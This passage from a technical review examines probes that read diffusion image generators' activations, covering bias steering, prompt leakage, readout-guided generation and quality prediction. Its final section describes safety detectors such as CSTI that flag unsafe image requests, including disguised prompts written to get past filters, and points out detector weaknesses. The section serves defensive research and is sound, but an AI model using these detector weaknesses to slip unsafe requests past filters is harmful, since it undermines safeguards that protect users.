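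Explicit prompts change what cross-attention contributes. "A photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" produce different vectors $v_j$, so the attribute reaches every image location directly from the text. A cross-attention probe could then score well without reading anything from the image, and later self-attention layers would inherit the same information. Zaleska and colleagues plotted gender accuracy under both kinds of prompt and describe the same overall pattern for both, with self-attention generally more accurate. This weakens their interpretation somewhat, because if self-attention also leads when the text supplies the gender, its lead is not specific to implicit decisions.

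### Changing the outcome at each kind of layer

To check that these layers influence the picture, Zaleska and colleagues also used their probes for steering, which means changing activations during generation to change the result. They scaled each probe's weights to a vector $s$ of length 1 and added a multiple of it,

$$h' = h + \alpha s,$$

at two to four selected layers from step 15 onward, when the probes were clearly better than guessing. A positive $\alpha$ pushed toward one gender and a negative $\alpha$ toward the other. For each batch of pictures, the program chose the direction at random, so successful steering should produce about equal numbers of men and women.

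The bias score is the distance between the groups' actual shares and equal shares. For two groups, if a fraction $p$ of the pictures show men, the score is $\sqrt2\,|p-0.5|$. The unmodified generator's gender score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and a score of 0.085 to about 56 to 44. The researchers also fine-tuned selected layers on pictures made from explicit prompts but paired with generic prompts.

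| Method | Gender bias | Age bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For all three attributes, steering worked much better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Zaleska and colleagues used the same blocks in both cases, but activations after the two kinds of layer may differ in typical size, so steering vectors of the same length may not be equally strong. In fine-tuning, however, training the cross-attention layers reduced age and race bias more than training the self-attention layers did. These results show that self-attention is an effective place to intervene, but they don't support the researchers'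 claim that it is the "true locus" of implicit decisions.

The decision also seems to be spread over many layers. In SDXL, which has 70 self-attention layers, the researchers steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama. Steering at the 20 layers with the most accurate probes worked for 83% of the pictures, and steering at all the layers worked for 91% but changed the pictures much more. Even steering at 20 randomly chosen layers worked for 51%.

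### Telling generic runs from explicit ones

Zaleska and colleagues tested whether implicit decisions differ inside the network from explicit instructions. For example, they collected pictures made from "a photo of a person" that CLIP classified as showing a man. They compared the activations with those from "a photo of a man" and trained a linear probe to tell which prompt had produced each set of activations. They repeated this for eight attributes.

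| Explicit prompt | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | 70.4% | 62.1% |
| "a photo of a woman" | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| "a photo of an older person" | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| "a photo of a younger person" | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| "a photo of a dark hair person" | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| "a photo of a light hair person" | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| "a photo of a happy person" | 80.4% | 79.3% |
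| "a photo of a sad person" | 73.7% | 56.8% |

The researchers compare these scores with a chance level of 50%, which is correct only if the held-out data contains equal numbers of both kinds of run. That may have been hard to arrange for "sad", since generic prompts probably produce few sad faces. Even with equal numbers, 56.8% would be reliably different from 50% only with more than about 200 held-out examples. The higher scores leave little doubt that the activations differ between the two kinds of run.

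Zaleska and colleagues conclude that default decisions and explicit instructions rely on distinct internal mechanisms. Their test can't establish this, because the two prompts also produce different pictures. Men generated from "a photo of a man" may have beards and suits more often than men generated from "a photo of a person". A probe could detect those differences even if the network handled both prompts the same way. Comparing the two prompts on the same noisy image would rule out this explanation.

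The test also doesn't show that a gender probe would fail under the other prompt, because the shift between the two kinds of run may be perpendicular to the gender probe's weights and so have no effect on it. The low accuracies suggest a rough limit on the damage. If both groups of activations form bell curves with the same standard deviation along the direction of the test's probe, an accuracy of 62.1% means that their averages are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, and 70.5% means about 1.1. If these whole shifts lay along the weights of the probe in the earlier worked example and moved both classes toward the threshold, that probe's accuracy would fall from 97.7% to about 87%. If they moved the classes away from the threshold, its accuracy would rise.

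That limit is approximate, because a better-trained classifier might have found a direction that separates the runs more clearly. The shifts are also larger for hair colour and youth, up to about 2.4 spreads, so a probe for those attributes could degrade more.

A proper test would apply the man–woman probe trained on generic prompts to runs with explicit prompts, and vice versa. Zaleska and colleagues already trained both probes, so the test would need no new training. The runs with explicit prompts should include pictures that contradict the text, to expose prompt leakage.

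### Steering with probes from either kind of prompt

Zaleska and colleagues came closest to such a test when they compared two versions of their gender steering, one with probes fitted on generic prompts and one with probes fitted on prompts such as "a headshot of a woman against a plain background". Both versions used the same layers, starting step and value of $\alpha$. The table also includes the gender result from the study's main comparison with other methods. Similarity compares CLIP's encodings of each picture before and after steering. A lower distance from real faces is better.

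| Gender steering | Bias | Similarity to original picture | Distance from real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes from generic prompts | 0.089 | 0.883 | 119.45 |
| Probes from specific prompts | 0.087 | 0.850 | 122.08 |
| Main reported result | 0.087 | 0.850 | 122.08 |

The two kinds of probe reduced bias equally well. The gap of 0.002 corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points in the share of men, or less than one picture in 500. Chance alone can produce a much larger gap, because the program chooses one direction for each whole batch. With batches of ten, for example, even perfect steering would give an average score of about 0.08 on 500 pictures, because random choices rarely split evenly.

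Probes trained with generic prompts changed the pictures slightly less than those trained with specific prompts, and the researchers found the results more natural. The wording of the specific prompts may explain this. Of the 11 examples in the supplement, six describe women, and four of those mention light, such as "soft lighting" or "warm sunset light". None of the five about men mentions light, but three mention an expression. If the complete set has the same imbalance, a probe could learn lighting along with gender, and steering toward "woman" would then also change the light.

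*EquiSteer* (2026), another method for reducing bias, avoids this problem by pairing its prompts. It combines nine male phrases and their female counterparts with the same 14 contexts, which gives 126 pairs such as "a man playing guitar" and "a woman playing guitar". Subtracting one prompt's representation from the other's should cancel most of what the context adds. *SCALEX* (2025) also derives directions from prompts, without training a classifier, and can use them to measure how strongly a generator associates a profession with a gender. Both methods work only if a direction found with prompts that state gender is still meaningful when the prompt leaves gender open.

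The steering results of Zaleska and colleagues give some support to that assumption, since the probes fitted on specific prompts worked on generic ones. But steering is an easier test than reading. It uses only the direction of the weights and drops the constant $b$, so an offset that would make a probe's threshold wrong has no effect. Steering also only requires that a push along the direction changes the picture, which two quite different directions could both do. The angle between the two sets of weights would show how similar they are, as it did in Noël's study of language models.

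The main gender result matches the specific-prompt version on every measure reported, including agreement with the text. This is odd because the study describes its method as fitting probes on generic prompts. Swapped row labels could explain the match, but the written discussion and the example pictures are both consistent with the labels as printed. The researchers mention adding more specific prompts when generic ones produced too few examples of a group. Their example is "a person with gray hair" for old age, and they don't say they did this for gender.

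The most likely explanation is that the main result came from probes fitted on explicit prompts. If so, the study's best-known gender figure shows successful transfer from explicit to generic prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two work differently. The main fine-tuning figures for all three attributes are identical to those labelled "cross-attention", but according to the supplement, fine-tuning for gender and age used the same layers as steering, which are all self-attention layers. The fine-tuning results are therefore weak evidence either way.

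### Ratings that belong to the word

The labels in the study of implicit decisions come from each finished picture. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) took their labels from the prompt instead and reached a very different conclusion about where a generator represents attributes.

The researchers used 1,000 nouns for common objects, each as a one-word prompt, and existing human ratings of those nouns on 229 attributes. The ratings run from 1 to 5, so "bear" might get a 5 for "is it dangerous?" and a 1 for "is it lightweight?". Stable Diffusion generated 50 pictures for each noun, using 50 steps per picture. The researchers fitted linear probes to the layers of the CLIP text encoder and to the U-Net's bottleneck and output at every step, and always tested them on nouns left out of the fitting.

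The probes worked almost everywhere. For the U-Net's final output, 99.74% of them beat chance in a test that compared their errors with errors on shuffled ratings. Average error was lowest at the text encoder's last layer, higher and nearly constant at the bottleneck, and highest at the U-Net's output, where it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the meaning comes from CLIP and that the diffusion process acts as a "visual decoder".

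The labels make this result likely. All 50 pictures of a bear have the same ratings, whether the bear is asleep, snarling or a cub. Since the rating depends only on the noun, anything else the generator adds acts as noise, and no probe on the U-Net could outperform the best possible predictor based on the noun alone. The result wasn't quite guaranteed, because the U-Net could have made the same information easier for a linear probe to read.

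Some of the results fit this explanation. Across the whole system, the probes predicted non-spatial attributes, such as "do you love it?", more accurately than spatial ones, such as "does it have corners?". The researchers found this surprising in a model trained to make pictures, but it is much less surprising if the probes mostly recover which noun was in the prompt. The probes also had little chance of detecting gender in these data. Nearly all the objects have the same rating for "is it a specific gender?", so it was one of the few attributes for which a probe on the text encoder failed the chance test in at least one split of the nouns.

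The experiment is therefore sound evidence about the text encoder, but as evidence about how the generator handles images, it is a clear case of prompt leakage. It does not conflict with the probes of Zaleska and colleagues, which had to predict something that the prompt left open and that varied between pictures. Braunstein and colleagues plan to collect ratings of the individual pictures, which would distinguish what the prompt states from what the picture shows. Researchers could then test whether a probe can tell a dangerous-looking bear from a harmless-looking one when both prompts say only "bear".

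### Stated and unstated details in the same picture

Yamamoto and colleagues tested both kinds of information on the same pictures. Their activation reader, which served earlier as a control for leakage, is called a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle. It takes activations from one of three blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, always from the prompted pass. A small convolutional network condenses the 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in the input of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The question follows as ordinary text.

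For training, the researchers generated 500,000 pictures, each from a different prompt, and had another language model write about 2.5 million questions and answers. Roughly 1 million concern facts stated in the prompt, and 1.5 million concern unstated details. The researchers trained a separate reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

The test used 3,000 questions of each kind about 1,000 new pictures. The table gives the percentages answered correctly at step 6. The vision model, Llama-3.2-11B, received a decoded version of the unfinished picture.

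| Source of the answer | Stated in the prompt | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, no activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Reader, another picture's activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Vision model, unfinished picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Reader, correct activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

Questions about unstated details are easier to guess, so the last row does not show that those details are easier to read. This is partly because of how the researchers screened the questions. They discarded a question about the prompt if a language model could guess the answer with at least medium confidence, but discarded a question about an unstated detail only if the confidence was high. The gain from using the correct picture's activations instead of another picture's is similar for both types, at 33 points for stated facts and 29 for unstated details.

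Probe accuracy on stated facts stayed about the same at later steps, while accuracy on unstated details tended to rise. The generator receives the prompt again at every step, so stated facts are as available at step 6 as at step 21, but unstated details have to emerge from the noise first. Probes could already read layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well at step 6, and improved little on them afterwards. They improved much more on textures, clothing, hair and colours, and their accuracy on the number of objects rose mainly between steps 13 and 21.

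Each step had its own reader, so these trends compare scores from different readers. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at step 6 could mean either that the generator hadn't settled the detail or that the reader couldn't extract it. The scores for stated facts are also well below those a language model achieved from the prompt alone. The image tokens at these blocks therefore don't give the reader a full copy of the text, even though every block mixes text and image.

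The researchers collected the 1,000 test prompts the same way as the training prompts, mainly from public collections of captions and prompts people had written for image generators. They removed exact duplicates, but close variants may remain. The results show that the reader works on new prompts of a familiar kind, as the depth probes of Chen and colleagues did, but not what it would output with an empty prompt or one that contradicts the picture.

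One supplementary experiment bears on whether stated and chosen attributes use the same parts of the network. Yamamoto and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in a stated attribute, such as a red or a blue door, and ranked 1,375 components of the generator by how much they influenced the reader's answers. They then attached small adapters to the top eight components and trained them to push the reader's answers toward "blue". On prompts that mentioned a door but no colour, 33% of the pictures showed a blue door, compared with 24.5% when they adapted eight components selected for a different attribute and 9.5% when they adapted eight random ones. Across four attributes, the averages were 34.4%, 16.9% and 8.1% respectively.

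Components found with explicit prompts therefore also affect attributes that the prompt leaves open. This is evidence, though not decisive, against a strict separation between stated attributes and those the model chooses. Because the adapters changed how the components work, the experiment shows that the components can control the colour of a door, but not that they determine it when the generator runs without the adapters.

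## Readers trained with an empty prompt and used during text-guided generation

Zaleska and colleagues steered pictures by changing activations, but a probe can also guide changes to the noisy image. If the probe's estimate of the layout differs from the layout a user wants, a program can work backwards through the network to find a small change to the image that brings the two closer. The probe has to work at every step of a prompted generation, although it may have learned from noised photographs without captions. An influential example is *Readout Guidance*, by Luo, Darrell and colleagues (2023), who trained their readers with an empty prompt for every photograph. The method is three years old and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but researchers still build on it.

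### How the readout heads work

Luo and colleagues call their readers readout heads. A head takes activations from the U-Net's decoder, using 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9 in SDXL. It converts them to the same resolution and number of channels, then averages them with learned weights. For pose, depth and edges, three convolutional layers turn the average into a picture, such as a stick figure on a black background. The pose head for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 8.5 million weights, so it can compute more than a linear probe, but it is much smaller than the classifier in *Revelio*.

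The researchers took training photographs from Pascal VOC and labelled them with other networks, using OpenPose for people's joints, MiDaS for depth and HED for edges. They added noise to each photograph, ran the frozen generator with an empty string as the prompt, and trained the head to match the label pixel by pixel. The head also receives the step number, so one head can be used throughout generation. The researchers didn't need captions because the prompt was empty. They report that this worked well, but don't report how it compared with using captions.

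The correspondence head, which finds the same point in two images, was trained on pairs of video frames. A tracking program marked the matching points in each pair, and training made the head's features similar at those points and different elsewhere.

During generation, the program compares the readout $\hat r$ with the user's target $r$ and changes the predicted noise:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + w\,\nabla_{z_t}\, d(r,\hat r).$$

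Here $d$ is the distance between target and readout, and $w$ sets the strength of the steering. The gradient $\nabla_{z_t} d$ is the direction of change in the noisy image that increases this distance fastest. Because the sampler removes the predicted noise from the image, adding the gradient to the prediction moves the image in the opposite direction, which brings the readout closer to the target. To compute the gradient, the program traces how each number in the noisy image affects the distance through the generator and the head, keeping the weights of both fixed.

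Luo and colleagues divide the gradient by its length, so every step has the same strength whatever the size of the disagreement. This reduced problems with contrast and saturation, but it also means that a wrong reading steers the image as strongly as a correct one. For pose, depth and edges, they steered only for the first 50 of 100 steps, because later steps mostly add fine detail.

### Results for pose, depth, edges and correspondence

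Only pose has a numerical test of how well the generated pictures followed the target. Luo and colleagues took 100 photographs of people from COCO, extracted each pose with OpenPose, and generated a new picture with that pose as the target. They ran OpenPose on the new picture and counted the joints that were close enough to the target, relative to the figure's size. ControlNet and T2I-Adapter are separately trained networks that feed the pose into the generator.

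| Generator | Control | Joints within 5% | Joints within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Readout head | 19.9% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ControlNet | 42.3% | 73.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ControlNet and readout head | 55.8% | 86.9% |
| SDXL | None | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| SDXL | Readout head | 24.3% | 46.2% |
| SDXL | T2I-Adapter | 24.1% | 49.5% |
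| SDXL | T2I-Adapter and readout head | 54.5% | 82.2% |

On SDXL, the head trained on 8,500 images did about as well as T2I-Adapter, which was trained on 3 million. A head trained on only 100 images still placed 15.2% of joints within the stricter limit. The combined results are also a kind of frozen transfer, because heads trained on the unmodified generator improved the poses without retraining even though ControlNet and T2I-Adapter change the generator's activations.

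The evidence for depth, edges and correspondence consists only of example pictures. The depth readouts reliably separated foreground from background but were often uneven within a single object. In one correspondence example, a user dragged a point on a photographed tiger to turn its head. Readout Guidance turned the whole head, whereas a rival method, DragDiffusion, only shifted the nose slightly.

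### Which pass the heads read

All these generations used a text prompt and classifier-free guidance, so the program ran a prompted pass and an unprompted pass at each step. Luo and colleagues do not explicitly say which pass the heads read. They write that their method works well with features from the "unconditional branch", a usual name for the unprompted pass, but the same sentence describes the empty prompt used for "all images", so it may refer only to training. Their supplement mentions that the program processed both passes in one batch, so the unprompted activations were available at every step, and the heads most likely used them.

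If the heads read the empty-prompt pass during generation, the text condition matches the one in training. A head trained on $h(z_t^{\text{photo}}, t, \varnothing)$ then receives $h(z_t(c), t, \varnothing)$, where $z_t(c)$ is the noisy image that the prompt $c$ helped produce. The prompt can affect the readout only through that image. If the heads instead read the prompted pass, they receive $h(z_t(c), t, c)$, so the prompt also affects the readout directly.

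The conclusion from the pose scores therefore depends on which pass the heads read. If they read the empty-prompt pass, the scores show that heads trained on photographs also work on unfinished generated pictures, but not whether they work with a text prompt. If they read the text-prompt pass, the scores would be good evidence that the heads still work when the prompt changes from empty to full. A researcher could settle the question by applying the same head to both passes and comparing each readout with the pose in the finished picture. This would need almost no extra computation, since guidance already runs both passes.

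Whether the prompt is empty may make little difference late in a generation. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) compares prompted and unprompted activations for photographs with very little noise (step 50). Maps of the activations' main components had similar spatial structure in every block, but a numerical measure of similarity changed substantially as the text's influence increased. Readout Guidance steers during the first half of generation, when the picture is much noisier and this comparison is least informative.

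### What matching the prompt protects against

When a reader uses activations from the unprompted pass, the prompt can affect its output only through the noisy image. For example, the prompt "a woman sitting on a sofa" can't bias the pose head toward a sitting figure unless the noisy image has already begun to contain one. Using the unprompted pass also avoids the constant shift that a new prompt might add to every activation.

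Such a shift would matter more here than in the gender steering of Zaleska and colleagues, which used only the direction of a probe's weights. Guidance with a readout head changes the picture to bring the readout close to a target value $r$. If a prompt added a constant error $b$ to the readout, the readout would reach the target when the true property equalled $r-b$, so guidance would steer the picture toward that value instead of $r$. Correspondence is less affected, because its target is a readout from a second picture. If both readouts contain the same error, they still match when the two pictures do.

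Even with a matching prompt, the noisy image may not resemble a noised photograph. A user can ask for an oil painting, and strong guidance can produce colours rare in photographs. Steering also moves the image away from the head's training data. Luo and colleagues show pictures that follow the target pose perfectly but have cartoonish colours or surreal, textureless scenes. In such cases the readout matches the target, so it doesn't reveal the picture's other flaws.

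An unprompted pass may also give the reader less information. Early in generation, the image is mostly noise, and the model can't use the text to work out what a faint shape is likely to become. Luo and colleagues still obtained early readouts in the one generation they display step by step, a painting of a man outdoors. The readouts showed a central figure at the first step and a rough silhouette within the first tenth of the process.

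On SDXL, even the two "empty" prompts may not match. The heads were trained with an encoded empty string, whereas Hugging Face's software uses zeros by default. If the researchers used that default, the heads received a different null input during generation. The pose scores on SDXL suggest that any such mismatch had a limited effect.

### An earlier edge reader trained with captions

A year before Readout Guidance, Voynov, Aberman and Cohen-Or (2022), in *Sketch-Guided Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, steered Stable Diffusion with a reader that used activations computed with a prompt. Their latent edge predictor takes activations from nine layers spread across the U-Net, resizes them to the same grid and joins them into one vector at each position. A small four-layer network then predicts the edges at that position. It processes each position separately, so it can't learn what a whole dog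 or chair looks like except through information already in the activations.

The predictor was trained on ImageNet pictures captioned with class names such as "shoes". During generation, it reads activations computed with the user's prompt, such as "A photograph of a windmill" or "An oil painting of a mountain in clouds". The text therefore differs from the training captions at every step, and the method depends on the predictor transferring from short class names to full prompts without retraining. Edges suit this transfer because a class name does not specify where the lines in a particular photograph run.

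Voynov and colleagues judged the transfer mostly by example pictures. Their method produced realistic images from free-hand sketches on which two other systems, pix2pix and PITI, did badly. It also worked reasonably well when they trained the predictor only on photographs of dogs, which they attribute to treating each position separately. The results were worse for cluttered sketches. The evidence on drawing style is mixed. In one experiment, different kinds of stroke produced the same shape, but in their conclusion the researchers describe the method as vulnerable to local stroke style.

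The researchers also varied the prompt while keeping the sketch fixed. A short, relevant description was enough for a plausible picture. Combining the prompt "a dog" with a sketch of another subject produced a dog that fitted the lines. When the prompt mentioned trees that were not in the sketch, one picture had trees in the shape of the sketched animal. An empty prompt usually gave unsatisfying results.

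The last result may be due to the predictor, which was always given a class name in training, or to the loss of classifier-free guidance. An empty prompt switches off guidance because both passes receive the same text, leaving no difference to amplify. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion tends to produce poorer pictures regardless of the predictor. Measuring the edge predictions' error on photographs, with and without class names, would separate these explanations.

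In a second application from the same study, Voynov and colleagues trained a similar network on 500 daytime and 500 night-time pictures to label each position as day or night. This is an early case of a reader that used activations extracted with an empty prompt in both training and generation. With the prompt "a photograph of an old city", it could make the scene look like day or night, or blend the two across one picture. Voynov and colleagues don't explain why they changed the procedure, but a caption that mentioned night would have leaked the label, which is a much smaller problem when predicting edges.

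### What later readers have kept and changed

*ReaDiT Guidance* (Mahajan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to diffusion transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. It kept the frozen generator, the noised Pascal VOC photographs and the labels from other networks. The main change is that its reader uses a single block. In Stable Diffusion 3, predicting one block's activations linearly from another's explained about 70% of the variation on average, so reading several blocks adds little new information. Readers trained on single blocks estimated depth better than one trained on the last ten blocks together.

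They also changed the steering to adjust the noisy image several times before each of the early steps, instead of adjusting the predicted noise once per step. The table compares their method with their own version of Readout Guidance on Stable Diffusion 3, using targets taken from generated pictures.

| Method | Depth error (lower is better) | Edge score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Readout Guidance | 0.370 | 0.578 |
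| Readout Guidance with the new steering | 0.372 | 0.699 |
| ReaDiT Guidance | 0.249 | 0.697 |

The gain on edges comes entirely from the new steering, while the gain on depth comes from the reader and its training. The pose results are harder to use because the study reports the same figures as different measures in two places.

Mahajan and colleagues don't specify which prompt they used in training or which pass the reader uses during generation. This matters more for FLUX.1-dev, which has no unprompted pass at default settings. To match an empty training prompt, the network would have to run an extra time at every adjustment. If the reader uses the prompted pass instead, the setup is the same as the 2022 arrangement, except that training may not have included captions.

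The results suggest that a picture can follow both the text and the target. When the pose came from one picture and the prompt described a couple shaking hands, the bodies followed the pose and the hands followed the prompt. Across the test prompts, a CLIP measure of agreement between picture and text was 36.1 without steering and 35.7 with it. These tests again assess only the finished pictures, so they don't show whether the readouts were accurate.

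*DualHeads* (2026), a method for training generators that need only a few steps, reads four blocks of a frozen Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rather than just one. Its four-step sampling uses a guidance scale of 1, at which an unprompted pass has no effect.

Research on photographs can keep the text the same in training and use, as *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does. *MMDiff* (2026) also reads noised photographs, and with activations from FLUX it reached a segmentation score of 78.9%. Diffusion Hyperfeatures, the U-Net method from which Luo and colleagues adapted their heads, scored 67.6%. The mismatch arises only when someone uses such a reader during prompted generation.

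### Predicting quality from attention to words

Some readers rely partly on information about the prompt, which an empty prompt would remove. *Mid-U Guidance*, a 2023 Weights & Biases article, describes steering Stable Diffusion with an aesthetic reader on the middle block of its U-Net, and treats the prompt information in those activations as useful to the reader. A reader depends on the prompt much more when the quality it measures includes how well the image follows the prompt.

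In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict the quality of a finished picture from the attention between image and text a few steps into generation. For each word in the prompt, they extract maps of how strongly each part of the image attends to that word. They train a small convolutional network to predict, from these maps and the step number, the score that ImageReward, a model of human preferences, gives the finished picture. They had noticed that when an object was missing from a picture, early attention to its name was often scattered instead of concentrated in one place.

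The network was trained on 15,000 captions from COCO and tested on 5,000 others, with 25 steps per picture. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 if both sets of scores rank the pictures in the same order.

| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
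| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

At step 5, AUROC for telling the better half of the pictures from the worse half was between 0.84 and 0.88. These figures would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues selected test pictures to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. Qwen-Image's lower scores might be related to its template tokens, which receive much of the attention to text but are not among the word maps the probe uses.

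After training only on FLUX, the probe also transferred to another generator, SDXL, with a rank correlation of 0.70. A probe trained on SDXL reached 0.73, though the two tests used different image sizes. In a separate test, the correlation was 0.72 for simple prompts and 0.68 for complex ones.

Differences in prompt difficulty could explain part of both results. Some prompts are harder than others for any generator, so a probe could predict low quality by recognising a difficult prompt, for example from the number of objects named in it. Such a probe would work on new prompts and new generators without learning much about the picture in progress. Cui and colleagues don't report how well a predictor does with only the prompt, a comparison that Yamamoto and colleagues made for their activation reader.

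Their seed-selection test controls for this by keeping the prompt fixed. For each prompt, they started ten generations from different random noise, stopped them early, and completed only the one with the highest predicted score. On SDXL, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 for a random choice to 0.82, so the probe must detect something specific to each picture. On FLUX, the score rose only from 1.02 to 1.06, even though the correlation across prompts was higher than on SDXL. Either FLUX's ten pictures for each prompt differed little in quality, or much of that correlation came from differences between prompts.

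With an empty prompt, the probe has no word maps to read. The attention layers still produce weights, but on SDXL these cover only the start and end markers, and on FLUX they cover the filler positions. A new probe might learn to use those maps, but the existing one was trained on word maps, and Cui and colleagues did not test it without them. The target would also have to change, because ImageReward scores partly depend on how well a picture matches its prompt. Reading the unprompted pass may keep the text from affecting a pose head, but it would remove this probe's main source of information.

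## Safety detectors that compare prompted and unprompted activations

Some safety detectors subtract the generator's activation in the unprompted pass from its activation in the prompted pass. This removes much of what the two passes share and keeps what the prompt adds. The detectors are meant to stop an unsafe picture before the generator finishes it. Some users disguise unsafe requests to get past filters, so the detectors have to work on prompts unlike those used to fit them.

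A precursor, *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), used the size of text-conditional noise predictions to detect images that a generator had memorised from its training data. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues applied a related idea to unsafe content. Their detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), dates from October 2026.

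### From two passes to one score

Classifier-free guidance already runs both passes on the same noisy image at every step. CSTI records one middle layer in each pass and takes the difference,

$$D_t = h_\ell(z_t,t,c) - h_\ell(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

The layer stores many numbers at each position in the image, and each of these is called a channel. CSTI reduces each channel $j$ to two statistics over the $N$ positions, the mean and the root mean square (RMS):

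$$\mu_{t,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u D_{t,j,u},\qquad \rho_{t,j} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_u D_{t,j,u}^2}.$$

If a prompt raises a channel by 1 in half of the picture and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the mean change is 0 but the RMS change is 1.

CSTI computes these statistics at steps 5, 10 and 15 of a 50-step generation and joins them into one vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose middle block has 1,280 channels, the vector has 2 × 3 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers. CSTI standardises them, compresses them to the 128 combinations that vary most, and adds a constant to a weighted sum of those combinations. All these operations are linear, so CSTI is a linear probe on the 7,680 statistics.

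Li and colleagues fitted separate detectors for nudity and violence on each of five generators. Each detector was fitted on 144 plain examples of its concept and 256 benign examples, with no disguised prompts. CSTI makes one decision after step 15, and stopping there cut generation time by 61% to 72%. On SDXL, for example, the time fell from 6.6 to 1.9 seconds.

CSTI needs an unprompted pass, which FLUX.1-dev doesn't run at default settings. Many programs also let users replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid. CSTI would then subtract negative-prompt activations instead of the unprompted ones it subtracted during fitting, and Li and colleagues report no test of this.

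### Detection on plain and disguised prompts

The main test used six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, some plain and some disguised. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag at most 15 of 300 benign test prompts, a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They compared CSTI with six other detectors, including three that also work during generation. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes IGD, which feeds the noise predicted in the prompted pass to a small neural network. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) describes Wukong, which takes a U-Net activation from the prompted pass and reuses the generator's cross-attention weights to look for seven unsafe concepts. The third, DAG, looks for harmful concepts in cross-attention maps. It detected only 43% to 60%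 of unsafe prompts on average, depending on the generator.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that CSTI, IGD and Wukong detected, on average and on the collection where each detector did worst.

| Generator | CSTI, average | CSTI, worst | IGD, average | IGD, worst | Wukong, average | Wukong, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9 | 83.1 | 90.8 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 76.8 |
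| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 72.9 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| SDXL | 94.8 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| Z-Image | 95.8 | 91.7 | 79.8 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 48.3 |

CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and collection. Its lowest score was on MMA-Diffusion, a collection of disguised nudity prompts, in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On the other four generators, it scored lowest on violence prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts written by real users. The averages weight nudity and violence equally, so each violence collection counts three times as much as each nudity collection.

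CSTI fitted its weights on plain prompts and kept them fixed for every collection, and the detector still largely worked on disguised prompts. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the benign test prompts, so the table shows how well each detector separates unsafe prompts from benign ones, not how it would perform with a threshold fixed in advance.

The drop in the rival detectors' scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image calls for some caution, because Li and colleagues had to adapt some of the detectors to new architectures. Wukong reuses U-Net cross-attention layers, which neither model has. IGD's classifier takes every value in the noise prediction as input. Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts 16,384 values at its usual image size, but the two newer models predict 262,144 at the size tested, which makes overfitting more likely. CSTI avoids this problem by using summary statistics,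 whose number doesn't grow with image size.

### What the subtraction removes

Suppose that the picture and the prompt contributed to the activation separately, so that $h_\ell(z,t,c) = a(z,t) + b(c,t)$. Both passes use the same noisy image, and the difference would be

$$D_t = [a(z_t,t) + b(c,t)] - [a(z_t,t) + b(\varnothing,t)] = b(c,t) - b(\varnothing,t).$$

The picture's contribution cancels out when the unprompted activation is subtracted from the prompted one. Suppose the empty prompt contributes 0 to a channel, the real prompt adds 2 and the picture adds 3. The two passes give 5 and 3, a difference of 2. If another picture from the same prompt adds −1, the passes give 1 and −1, and the difference is still 2. A detector based on $D_t$ would therefore give every picture from one prompt the same score. It might be very good at recognising unsafe requests, because differences between pictures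 would no longer obscure the text's effect, but it could not distinguish a harmless picture from an unsafe one generated from the same prompt.

The subtraction keeps the prompt's direct influence, while reading the unprompted pass keeps only the indirect influence.

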